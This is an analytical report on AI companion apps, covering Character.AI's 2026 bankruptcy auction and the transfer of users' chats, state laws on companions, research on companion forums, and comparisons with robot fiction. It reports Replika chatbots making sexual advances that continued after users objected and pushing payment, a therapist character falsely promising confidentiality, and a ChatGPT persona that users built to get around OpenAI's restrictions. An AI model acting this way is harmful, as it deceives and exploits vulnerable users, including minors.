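The announcement to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), said that the app was still running but would close if nobody made a suitable offer. It explained how to delete accounts or export data. The company expected some users to take the news badly, and the announcement linked to a page of support resources, whereas when Replika changed in 2023, volunteer moderators had posted the hotline numbers.

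The business went to auction in two parts, and press reports give four prices that are easy to confuse.

| Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The opening cash bid for the app, from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which also offered to take on some liabilities |
| $24.7 million | The cash in the same bidder's winning offer |
| Over $32 million | The whole winning offer, including consideration other than cash |
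| $20 million | Disney's separate bid for a licence to some of the technology |

The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) and the company's own *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* describe the same deal, although one headline figure is a third higher than the other. The two sales together total about $52 million, roughly a twentieth of investors' 2023 valuation of the company.

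Disney's licence to the technology is perpetual but non-exclusive, so others can use it too, and it doesn't include the app or the chats. A year earlier Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters from the app, complaining that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative and dangerous to children. Disney has said it will hire most of the company's workforce, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The app may therefore pass to a new owner without most of the people who know how its safety systems work.

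Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November 2026, and Character.AI picked it as the opening bidder the next day. The company asked the court to keep the name of its backer secret. Before the auction the judge required disclosure, and the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Immersive Holdings, which had offered $22.5 million plus non-cash consideration, will take over if the deal falls through, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

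Neither sale is final. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set the hearing for 3 and 4 December, but Judge Brendan Shannon is now due to hold it on 7 and 8 December. If he approves the sales, the company expects to complete both around the end of the month.

### Who gets the conversations?

A buyer that wants to run Character.AI needs its accounts, which contain years of private conversations. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the sale would also cover IP addresses, data related to users' locations, and the risk scores the company assigned to people its systems flagged. Presumably the company created those scores to protect people.

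The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November contained few protections for users. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that it required a court order letting the chats move without asking anyone's permission again and clearing the buyer of liability for what the characters had said before the sale. Character.AI's promises about users' consent and age checks lapsed when the sale closed, and the buyer made no promises about privacy or safety after the sale.

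Forty-one states and the District of Columbia objected, asking the court to reject these terms or at least to leave out children's conversations and other sensitive information. An earlier notice from 40 attorneys general had set out what they wanted from any buyer, including age checks that go beyond asking for a birthdate, no characters posing as doctors or therapists, and a chance for every user to delete their data before a sale. The states had negotiated with the company over similar terms before it went bankrupt, but had not reached an agreement. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that nothing obliges a new owner to keep the limits on teenagers, because the company adopted them voluntarily.

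California's attorney general says that the company promised not to sell users' data, but Bot Mutiny reads the privacy policy as allowing the data to be passed on if the business was transferred. The difference matters because American bankruptcy law gives customers' data extra protection if the company promised not to pass it on.

Characters had also promised some users confidentiality. When consumer groups tested one posing as a therapist, it told the tester that anything shared would stay between the two of them (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). Therapists do say such things, so a language model playing one is likely to say them too. Nobody at the company had decided to make that promise, and the character had no way to keep it.

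The company made a partial concession on 2 December, announcing that it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. It also objected to calling the deal a sale of data, saying it was transferring the chats so that existing users could continue with their characters without interruption.

The exception depends on the company knowing who is under 18. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 when she signed up counts as an adult unless the age checks have identified her as a minor, and her conversations will move with everyone else's. The states had already warned the court that the company had probably classified many minors' data as adults' data.

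### The rules that followed

A few months after Garcia sued, New York became the first state to pass a law regulating AI companions. California followed with Senate Bill 243, which Garcia supported. The European Union's AI Act has a more general rule on disclosure.

| Rule | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York, General Business Law, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Detect signs that a user is thinking of suicide or self-harm and refer them to crisis services. Tell users that the companion isn't human, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours in a continuing conversation. |
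| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. For users known to be minors, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Design systems that talk to people so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. |

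New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, a person harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The US Federal Trade Commission has so far asked companies for information. In September 2025 it ordered seven, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm to children, and what they do with personal information from conversations. The commission can demand such answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The following month, senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

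The state laws deal best with emergencies. A companion that recognises a user in danger and gives them a crisis line would address part of what the families alleged. The reminders seem much weaker. The average Character.AI user, at two hours a day, would never reach the three-hour mark. Telling people they are talking to a machine does little about attachment, since most of the devoted users in the interviews and news reports already knew it. California's extra protections for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so a false birthdate gets around them.

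Neither state law prohibits designing a companion to keep its user talking. An early version of the California bill would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, a technique used in slot machines, but legislators removed that restriction.

### A nursemaid and a doll

Asimov's first robot story, "Robbie", appeared in a magazine in 1940 under the title "Strange Playfellow". Robbie is the nursemaid of eight-year-old Gloria Weston. He can't speak, but he plays hide-and-seek with her and loves to hear her tell "Cinderella". Her mother wants him gone. She doesn't trust a machine when nobody knows what it's thinking, and she complains that Gloria won't play with other children. People in the village think Robbie is dangerous, and New York has banned robots from its streets at night.

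Gloria's father gives in. Her parents take her to a show, and she comes home to find a dog in Robbie's place. She doesn't want the dog. They try to distract her with a trip to New York, but she assumes they have gone there to look for Robbie. Her father arranges a tour of a robot factory where he knows Robbie is working. Gloria runs towards Robbie into the path of a tractor, he saves her, and her mother lets him stay.

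More than 80 years before Character.AI, Asimov described a child who prefers an artificial friend to other children, a parent who becomes frightened, restrictions on robots, and the child's grief when adults take the friend away. Character.AI's treatment of teenagers in 2025 somewhat resembled Mrs Weston's decision to remove Gloria's robot, although the teenagers got a few weeks' warning and Gloria got none. The company offered them Stories as a replacement, much as Gloria's parents offered her a dog.

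Asimov, however, sided with Robbie and wrote the plot to prove the mother wrong. He was tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers. In "Robbie", a machine built to look after a child does so, and the danger comes from separating them. A reader who applied the story to companion apps would conclude that worried parents should relax. But Robbie is safe partly because he is mute. He can't flatter Gloria, pretend to be a doctor or agree with her when agreeing could harm her.

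*M3GAN* (2022), directed by Gerard Johnstone, is told from the parent's side. Gemma designs toys for a company called Funki. Her niece Cady comes to live with her after a car crash kills the girl's parents. Gemma has no idea how to comfort her, so she brings home M3GAN, a child-sized prototype android, and tells it to protect Cady from physical and emotional harm. Cady soon wants nobody else. A therapist warns Gemma about the attachment, and when Gemma separates them, Cady lashes out. Meanwhile, Gemma's boss is hurrying to launch the doll. M3GAN kills a neighbour's dog, the neighbour, and other people who get in its way.

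M3GAN's instruction is close to the First Law as Herbie understood it in "Liar!", but she obeys it by removing whoever upsets Cady. The film is more useful on the adults than on the robot, showing a guardian who is relieved to hand over a grieving child and a company that wants to sell before it understands what it has made. Kentucky accuses Character.AI's founders of similar haste, and quotes Shazeer saying he wanted to "launch as fast as we can".

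Johnstone's film came out three months after Character.AI opened, so it can't have predicted the app, though it came before the deaths and lawsuits. It would have led parents to watch for the wrong harm, a machine that attacks people outside the family. In the real allegations, the machine endangers the child, and does so only by talking.

Both stories also have an adult bring the companion home, where the whole family can see what it does. Character.AI was free to try and ran on a phone, so no adult had to buy it for a teenager, and Kentucky alleges that children used it without their parents knowing. Of the stories compared here, Tanith Lee's *The Silver Metal Lover* comes closest to this, because its teenage heroine buys her robot behind her mother's back.

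### Characters written by other users

Stories about artificial companions nearly always have a maker to blame. Spalanzani builds Olimpia, and Gemma builds M3GAN. On Character.AI, a character's creator may be a stranger, possibly a teenager, who typed a few lines and forgot about it. When a character does harm, its creator and the company whose model runs it can each blame the other.

The television series *Star Trek: Voyager* came near this arrangement in its 2000 episode "Fair Haven". The spaceship's pilot, Tom Paris, creates an Irish village for the holodeck, a room that can simulate solid, talking characters, and the rest of the crew visit it. Captain Janeway likes the barman, Michael Sullivan, but finds him a poor match, so she has the computer make him better educated and more outspoken, and delete his wife. She falls for the new version and is embarrassed by her feelings. In the end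 she orders the computer never to let her change him again.

In the Star Trek: Voyager episode "Fair Haven", one user writes a character, and another edits his persona and becomes attached to him. The episode also raises doubts about a romance with someone you can edit. It anticipated this kind of attachment 22 years before Character.AI. But the holodeck is on a ship whose crew all know one another, no company makes money from Janeway's evenings in the village, and she is an adult who can laugh at herself. The writers had no reason to imagine millions of strangers publishing characters for one another's children.

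### A companion's memory as an asset

None of the stories compared here has a bankrupt company selling what people told their companions. Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* comes closest. In it, a firm that wants copies of the digital pets would also get their memories, but it has to persuade each owner. Character.AI's users are not getting that choice, because the contract called for a court order making their consent unnecessary.

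Centillion, in Ken Liu's "The Perfect Match", also holds its users' secrets, but it is too rich and powerful to fail. A company that fails may be worse for its users' privacy than one that thrives, because it has no reputation left to protect and owes money to creditors who want the best price for its data.

*Blade Runner 2049* shows that a companion who knows her owner well is also a record that other people can read. Joi has K delete her backup because anyone who searched his flat could get at her memories of him, though the threat in the film comes from pursuers rather than creditors.

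Users of Character.AI can still do roughly what K did, by exporting their data and deleting their accounts before the sale closes. But a character's sense of who a user is depends on their old conversations, so deleting them also means losing the companion.

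## What else did the stories get wrong or leave out?

Most fictional companions have bodies, and some writers put more effort into the body than into anything else. A Character.AI companion is little more than text, so a user can lose it by deleting text.

### Flesh, hair and phonographs

In *Tomorrow's Eve* (1886), by Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam, a young English lord called Ewald is ready to kill himself over a singer, Alicia Clary. He adores her body but finds her conversation unbearably vulgar. A fictional Thomas Edison offers to copy the body and replace the conversation. He has already built an android called Hadaly, and he spends many chapters explaining her flesh, teeth, hair and walk. He makes her look so much like Alicia that Ewald, walking with her in the garden, mistakes her for Alicia. Ewald decides to take Hadaly home, but loses her when the ship catches fire.

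Hadaly speaks through golden phonographs in her chest, which play lines Edison bought from leading poets and thinkers and recorded in Alicia's voice. Edison accepts that a line may not fit what Ewald has just said, because he expects Ewald to find the meaning he wants in it.

Companion apps have needed something like the android's phonographs far more than its artificial flesh. A language model also makes a lover's speech out of other people's writing, though it can respond to what the user has just typed. People confided in ELIZA even though it communicated only in text, and *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) treats this as early evidence that a technology needn't be humanlike for people to become attached to it. The products that gained millions of users were apps, though some makers did try to build the whole woman. An essay in *The Common Reader* describes sex dolls with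 AI heads on silicone bodies and expects them to become the robots of science fiction very soon.

Some users still want their companions to have bodies, though. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. Pictures of users with their companions were the largest of six themes and made up about a fifth of the discussion. Some members wear wedding rings. One sent photographs of rings to an AI fiancé called Kasper, which picked one. Another considered ordering a pillowcase printed with the companion's portrait.

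Villiers assumed that love begins with a beautiful body and that the conversation must then be made to match. Many people on the forum fell for the conversation and made the pictures later. They are also more forgiving than Ewald. One user called an anniversary picture perfect although it showed the companion with two left arms and a misspelled greeting.

### Women with AI boyfriends

In most of the love stories compared here, from Pygmalion to K, a man owns an artificial woman. The exceptions, in which a woman has an artificial man, include the stories of Claire Belmont, Martha, Jane in *The Silver Metal Lover* and Alma in *I'm Your Man*. Real men like Travis Butterworth fit the usual pattern, but a reader who knew only the stories wouldn't expect so many women to use the apps.

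A Chinese student made one such relationship famous. In March 2024 she posted a video on the social network Xiaohongshu under the name Midnight Howling Husky. It showed her talking to ChatGPT, which was using a foul-mouthed male persona that users had devised to get around OpenAI's restrictions. She asked what it would think if she had a crush on it, and it told her to go ahead but not to expect a dinner date.

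*Open AI-Romance with ChatGPT, Ready for Your Cyborg Lover?* (Xie, 2024) describes how the persona later acted jealous when a colleague gave the student flowers. When she introduced it to her mother, it promised the mother in Chinese that it would take good care of her daughter. The student remarked that it didn't usually talk like that. She had more than 944,000 followers on a platform whose users were 88.8 percent female, and many of her followers wanted a boyfriend like hers. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China. The persona also spoke mainly English, so one follower regretted having slept through English lessons at school.

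None of this shows what proportion of companion users are women. Followers may only be watching, and slightly more than half of the visitors to OpenAI's website at the time were men. The name of the Reddit forum MyBoyfriendIsAI suggests that its members are mostly women, and a sister forum for AI girlfriends had a single post when Pataranutaporn's team looked. But MyBoyfriendIsAI also welcomes men with AI girlfriends, Reddit doesn't show a writer's gender, and men may gather on forums for particular apps. Chang and colleagues cite a survey in which as many as 19 percent of American adults had used AI for romance or sex, but that figure combines men and women.

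Villiers's Ewald wants an artificial woman because he despises a real one's mind. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) reports interviews with women who used the AI boyfriend on Soul, a Chinese social app. Some attributed its appeal to how society treats women. One said that society is unfriendly to them, and another saw evidence of women's weaker position in real relationships. Not all of them wanted a docile partner. One compared hers to a domineering CEO, a stock hero of Chinese romance novels. If that comparison is typical, some AI boyfriends draw on romance fiction, which a search through science fiction would miss.

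### Attachments that began with a task

Many people who love an AI companion say they never went looking for one. Of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues examined, 10.2 percent described a relationship that began by accident and 6.5 percent described one that began with a deliberate search. Among the posts that described how the relationship began, then, about three in five were about unplanned ones. Most of the unplanned relationships started with practical use. One poster wrote that she and "Mac" had spent months on creative projects, problem-solving and poetry. Another opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, began to say please and thank you, and ended up calling it Edgar Bloom.

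The forum's members also most often chose a product that its maker doesn't sell as a companion. ChatGPT or another OpenAI system was the partner in 36.7 percent of posts, Character.AI in 2.6 percent and Replika in 1.6 percent.

These figures probably exaggerate how often attachment happens by accident. Replika's users have their own forum, so they have less reason to post on this one. New members also have a motive to say that they weren't looking, because it counters the suspicion that they were desperate. Many add that they have friends, a family or a job. The researchers used a language model to classify the posts, and its agreement with a second model was only moderate.

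Some of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had also fallen for general assistants, yet most people surveyed for OpenAI's own study didn't consider ChatGPT a friend. Both can be true because many of the people who love an AI love a general assistant, but they are a small share of the people who use one.

Fiction was right that people could come to love a useful machine, and it did better on this than on bodies. Helen O'Loy is a housekeeping robot, Tony comes to Claire Belmont's house to do chores, and Samantha in *Her* starts by sorting email. But the stories leave out the work the owner does to turn a useful machine into a beloved one.

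Members of the forum write tutorials on keeping a companion's personality steady. They tell the chatbot when it has sounded cold and praise it when it gets the tone right. One member recommends having the companion describe its own style once, then pasting that description into ChatGPT's settings whenever the style drifts. Companion apps supply a similar persona, but here the user writes it with the chatbot's help. Another member planned to list the companion's mood, health, sleep and hunger, and to set each one at random before a conversation.

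In Ovid, the sculptor both makes and owns his companion. Later writers split these roles between two characters. These users are again both maker and owner, but they make their companions with models that belong to OpenAI.

### Wrong names and unwanted advances

None of the fictional companions compared here forgets who its owner is. They go wrong in more dramatic ways. Herbie reads minds, M3GAN kills the neighbour, and Helen O'Loy develops feelings.

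Real companions forget things and change. A woman who used Soul's AI boyfriend said that it sometimes called her by the wrong name. A member of MyBoyfriendIsAI had a deep conversation with a companion called Lior and found the next day that a glitch had deleted almost all of it. Others noticed their companions changing a little after every absence. Fabes found that 21 percent of Reddit posts about the writer's own companion were mainly about memory, changes of personality, or comparing and moving between apps. Price can also interrupt a relationship. After OpenAI limited GPT-4o to subscribers, one user whose companion ran on it applied for 13-hour work shifts to pay to get him back.

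Unwanted sexual advances are a different kind of fault, and some Replika users have complained of them in reviews. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English reviews of the app posted on the Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews, then used software to pick out the 35,105 negative ones. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, which the researchers defined as unwelcome sexual behaviour that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. That definition depends on how the user feels, so it can apply to a machine that intends nothing. Human readers rejected 240 of the flagged reviews as false alarms and sorted the remaining 800.

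| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual pictures, or requests for the user's pictures | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual talk that led to a request for payment | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety settings or commands that failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing roleplay | 23 | 2.9% |
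| Harassment without further detail | 317 | 39.6% |

(Some reviews fall into more than one category.)

Replika told one reviewer in the seventh message that it had "missed" them, and offered blurred lingerie pictures. Another reviewer had chosen the brother setting to prevent flirting, but Replika flirted anyway. Some wrote that they had typed "no" or "stop" several times without effect.

The 800 reviews are about 2 percent of the negative ones, so most unhappy users were unhappy about something else. The true number is probably higher. The researchers checked the reviews that the model had flagged but not the great majority that it had passed over, and they had removed the longest reviews, in which people explain most. Complaints peaked at 2.97 percent of a month's reviews in December 2022, when Luka let male avatars send erotic selfies, three months after female ones. (The paper gives the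 year as 2023, which is after its data end.)

Complaints about unwanted sexual messages fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual content in February 2023. The filter that left Butterworth with "a shell" of Lily Rose therefore also helped people who had wanted only a friend. None of the stories compared here shows a company that has to take a lover away from some customers to fix a fault for others.

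Several stories contain unwelcome advances that their authors thought charming or useful. Del Rey's Helen O'Loy wins Dave by pursuing him, and a kiss from Asimov's Tony gives Claire confidence. Del Rey and Asimov could make the advances end well because they decided what the owner secretly wanted. Replika's developers couldn't know that about each user, and the reviewers who typed "no" did not want the app's advances.

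### Murdered wives and waking robots

Ira Levin's *The Stepford Wives* (1972) takes place in a Connecticut town whose women seem to care only about housework. Joanna Eberhart, a photographer, has just moved there with her husband and children. One man from the local Men's Association sketches her, and another records her reading lists of words. Her two closest friends become contented housewives, one after the other, and she comes to suspect that the husbands are killing their wives and replacing them with robots. At the end, a newcomer meets Joanna in the supermarket and finds her placid and no longer much interested in photography.

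In Levin's novel the robots are barely characters, and the victims are the women they replace. Sierra Greer's *Annie Bot* (2024) is told from the robot's side. Annie is a custom-made girlfriend programmed to please her owner, Doug, a lonely divorced man in New York. He buys her clothes and limits her time online, and she adjusts her libido to his moods. He also switches on a mode that lets her teach herself. According to Publishers Weekly, she experiments with free will and has a tryst with his best friend, and when Doug finds out, she flees to look for the technician who programmed her. Doug likes Annie more as she becomes more human, but becoming more human also gives her wishes that aren't his.

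People who live with AI companions mostly argue about other things. The table shows the main topics of all the Reddit posts that Fabes classified.

| Main topic | Posts about the writer's own companion | Other posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, advice, subscriptions and company policy | 18% | 43% | 32% |
| The relationship itself | 39% | 8% | 22% |
| Memory, personality changes and switching apps | 21% | 14% | 17% |
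| Storytelling and roleplay | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| AI consciousness and ethics | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Everything else | 3% | 15% | 9% |

Technical and company matters were the most common topics overall, even though the search terms favoured posts about love. Only one post in twenty was mainly about whether an AI has a mind or how people should treat it.

From 1.38 million posts on 60 Reddit forums, Chang and colleagues kept 3,383 whose writers clearly described their own romance with an AI. Between 2017 and 2025, discussion moved away from happy intimacy towards companies' rules, technical problems and consequences in users' lives. People tend to post when something breaks, so forums overstate how much goes wrong. The lawsuits and regulators' orders, including those over minors and the sale of users' data, were also disputes between companies and users or governments.

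The awakening plot does have parallels in real life, however. MyBoyfriendIsAI bans discussion of AI sentience because its moderators found that the topic tends to derail the forum, which suggests that members kept raising it. Some members describe companions that surprise them in ways Greer's readers would recognise. One proposed on one knee, and his companion refused, saying that a relationship between a human and an AI could never work. He kept courting her until she relented. A language model can write a refusal or a change of heart as easily as anything else, so neither is evidence of a will.

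### Books about men and women

Levin and Greer might fairly reply that they weren't trying to forecast technology. *The Stepford Wives* appeared at the height of the women's movement, and Joanna learns that the town once had a women's club, which invited the feminist Betty Friedan to speak. The novel is about what husbands would do to their wives if they could get away with it. The robots illustrate this, so it would be a misreading to fault the book because no company sells them.

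Greer described her novel in similar terms in a podcast interview, The Stacks' *Ep. 320 It’s Really Hard to Change the Patriarchy with Sierra Greer* (2024). She called Annie "an allegory for a woman who's in an abusive relationship" and said Doug represents the patriarchy. She needed a robot because people don't mind a man controlling his toaster. As Annie becomes more human, the same control becomes harder to excuse, and each reader has to decide when it became wrong. Greer said some readers thought of Annie as human on the first page, and others only when Annie began to wonder whether she deserved to be happy.

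This reading also fits the older stories. Pygmalion carves a woman because he is disgusted with real ones, and Edison keeps Alicia's body but discards her mind. *A synthetic sisterhood* (Bushwick, 2025) traces such figures from Galatea to Annie and treats them as reflecting anxieties about technology and gender roles.

A reviewer at Robotics Through Science Fiction finds *Annie Bot* much more scientifically plausible than comparable novels about domestic robots. But Greer told Shelf Awareness (*Sierra Greer*, 2024) that the novel was "not an AI idea in the first place". She knew as she wrote that a Google system had taught itself a better way to translate, but said such news didn't directly inform the story. The pandemic mattered more, because she knew how it felt to be shut in, as Annie is in Doug's apartment.

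Greer wrote *Annie Bot* before Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika, although the novel came out 13 months afterwards, in March 2024. On her Goodreads author page, *Sierra Greer*, she says she wrote it before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. She revised it with an editor, so later events could have influenced details. The novel didn't forecast companion apps either, since users had been having romances with Replika since about 2018. It is a commentary on how some men treat women, and it happened to come out when readers were thinking about chatbots.

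In Greer's story, buying Annie deepens Doug's shame because he is ashamed of needing her. He keeps her secret from nearly everyone. This part of the story closely matches the forum MyBoyfriendIsAI, where members describe hiding their companions from family, friends and colleagues, and 28.5 percent of the posts sought validation from people in the same position.

Greer's Doug enjoys Annie's discomfort and humiliation, and his cruelty is harder to match among app users. Chang and colleagues cite research warning that companion apps may encourage users to force AI partners into sexual submission, so some users may resemble him. But the forum attracts people who want to think well of their relationships, and several members worry about whether their companions consent, which Doug ignores. One wrote of loving a companion who was "just" code, not knowing how other members' companions came to agree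 to a relationship, and not wanting to force it.
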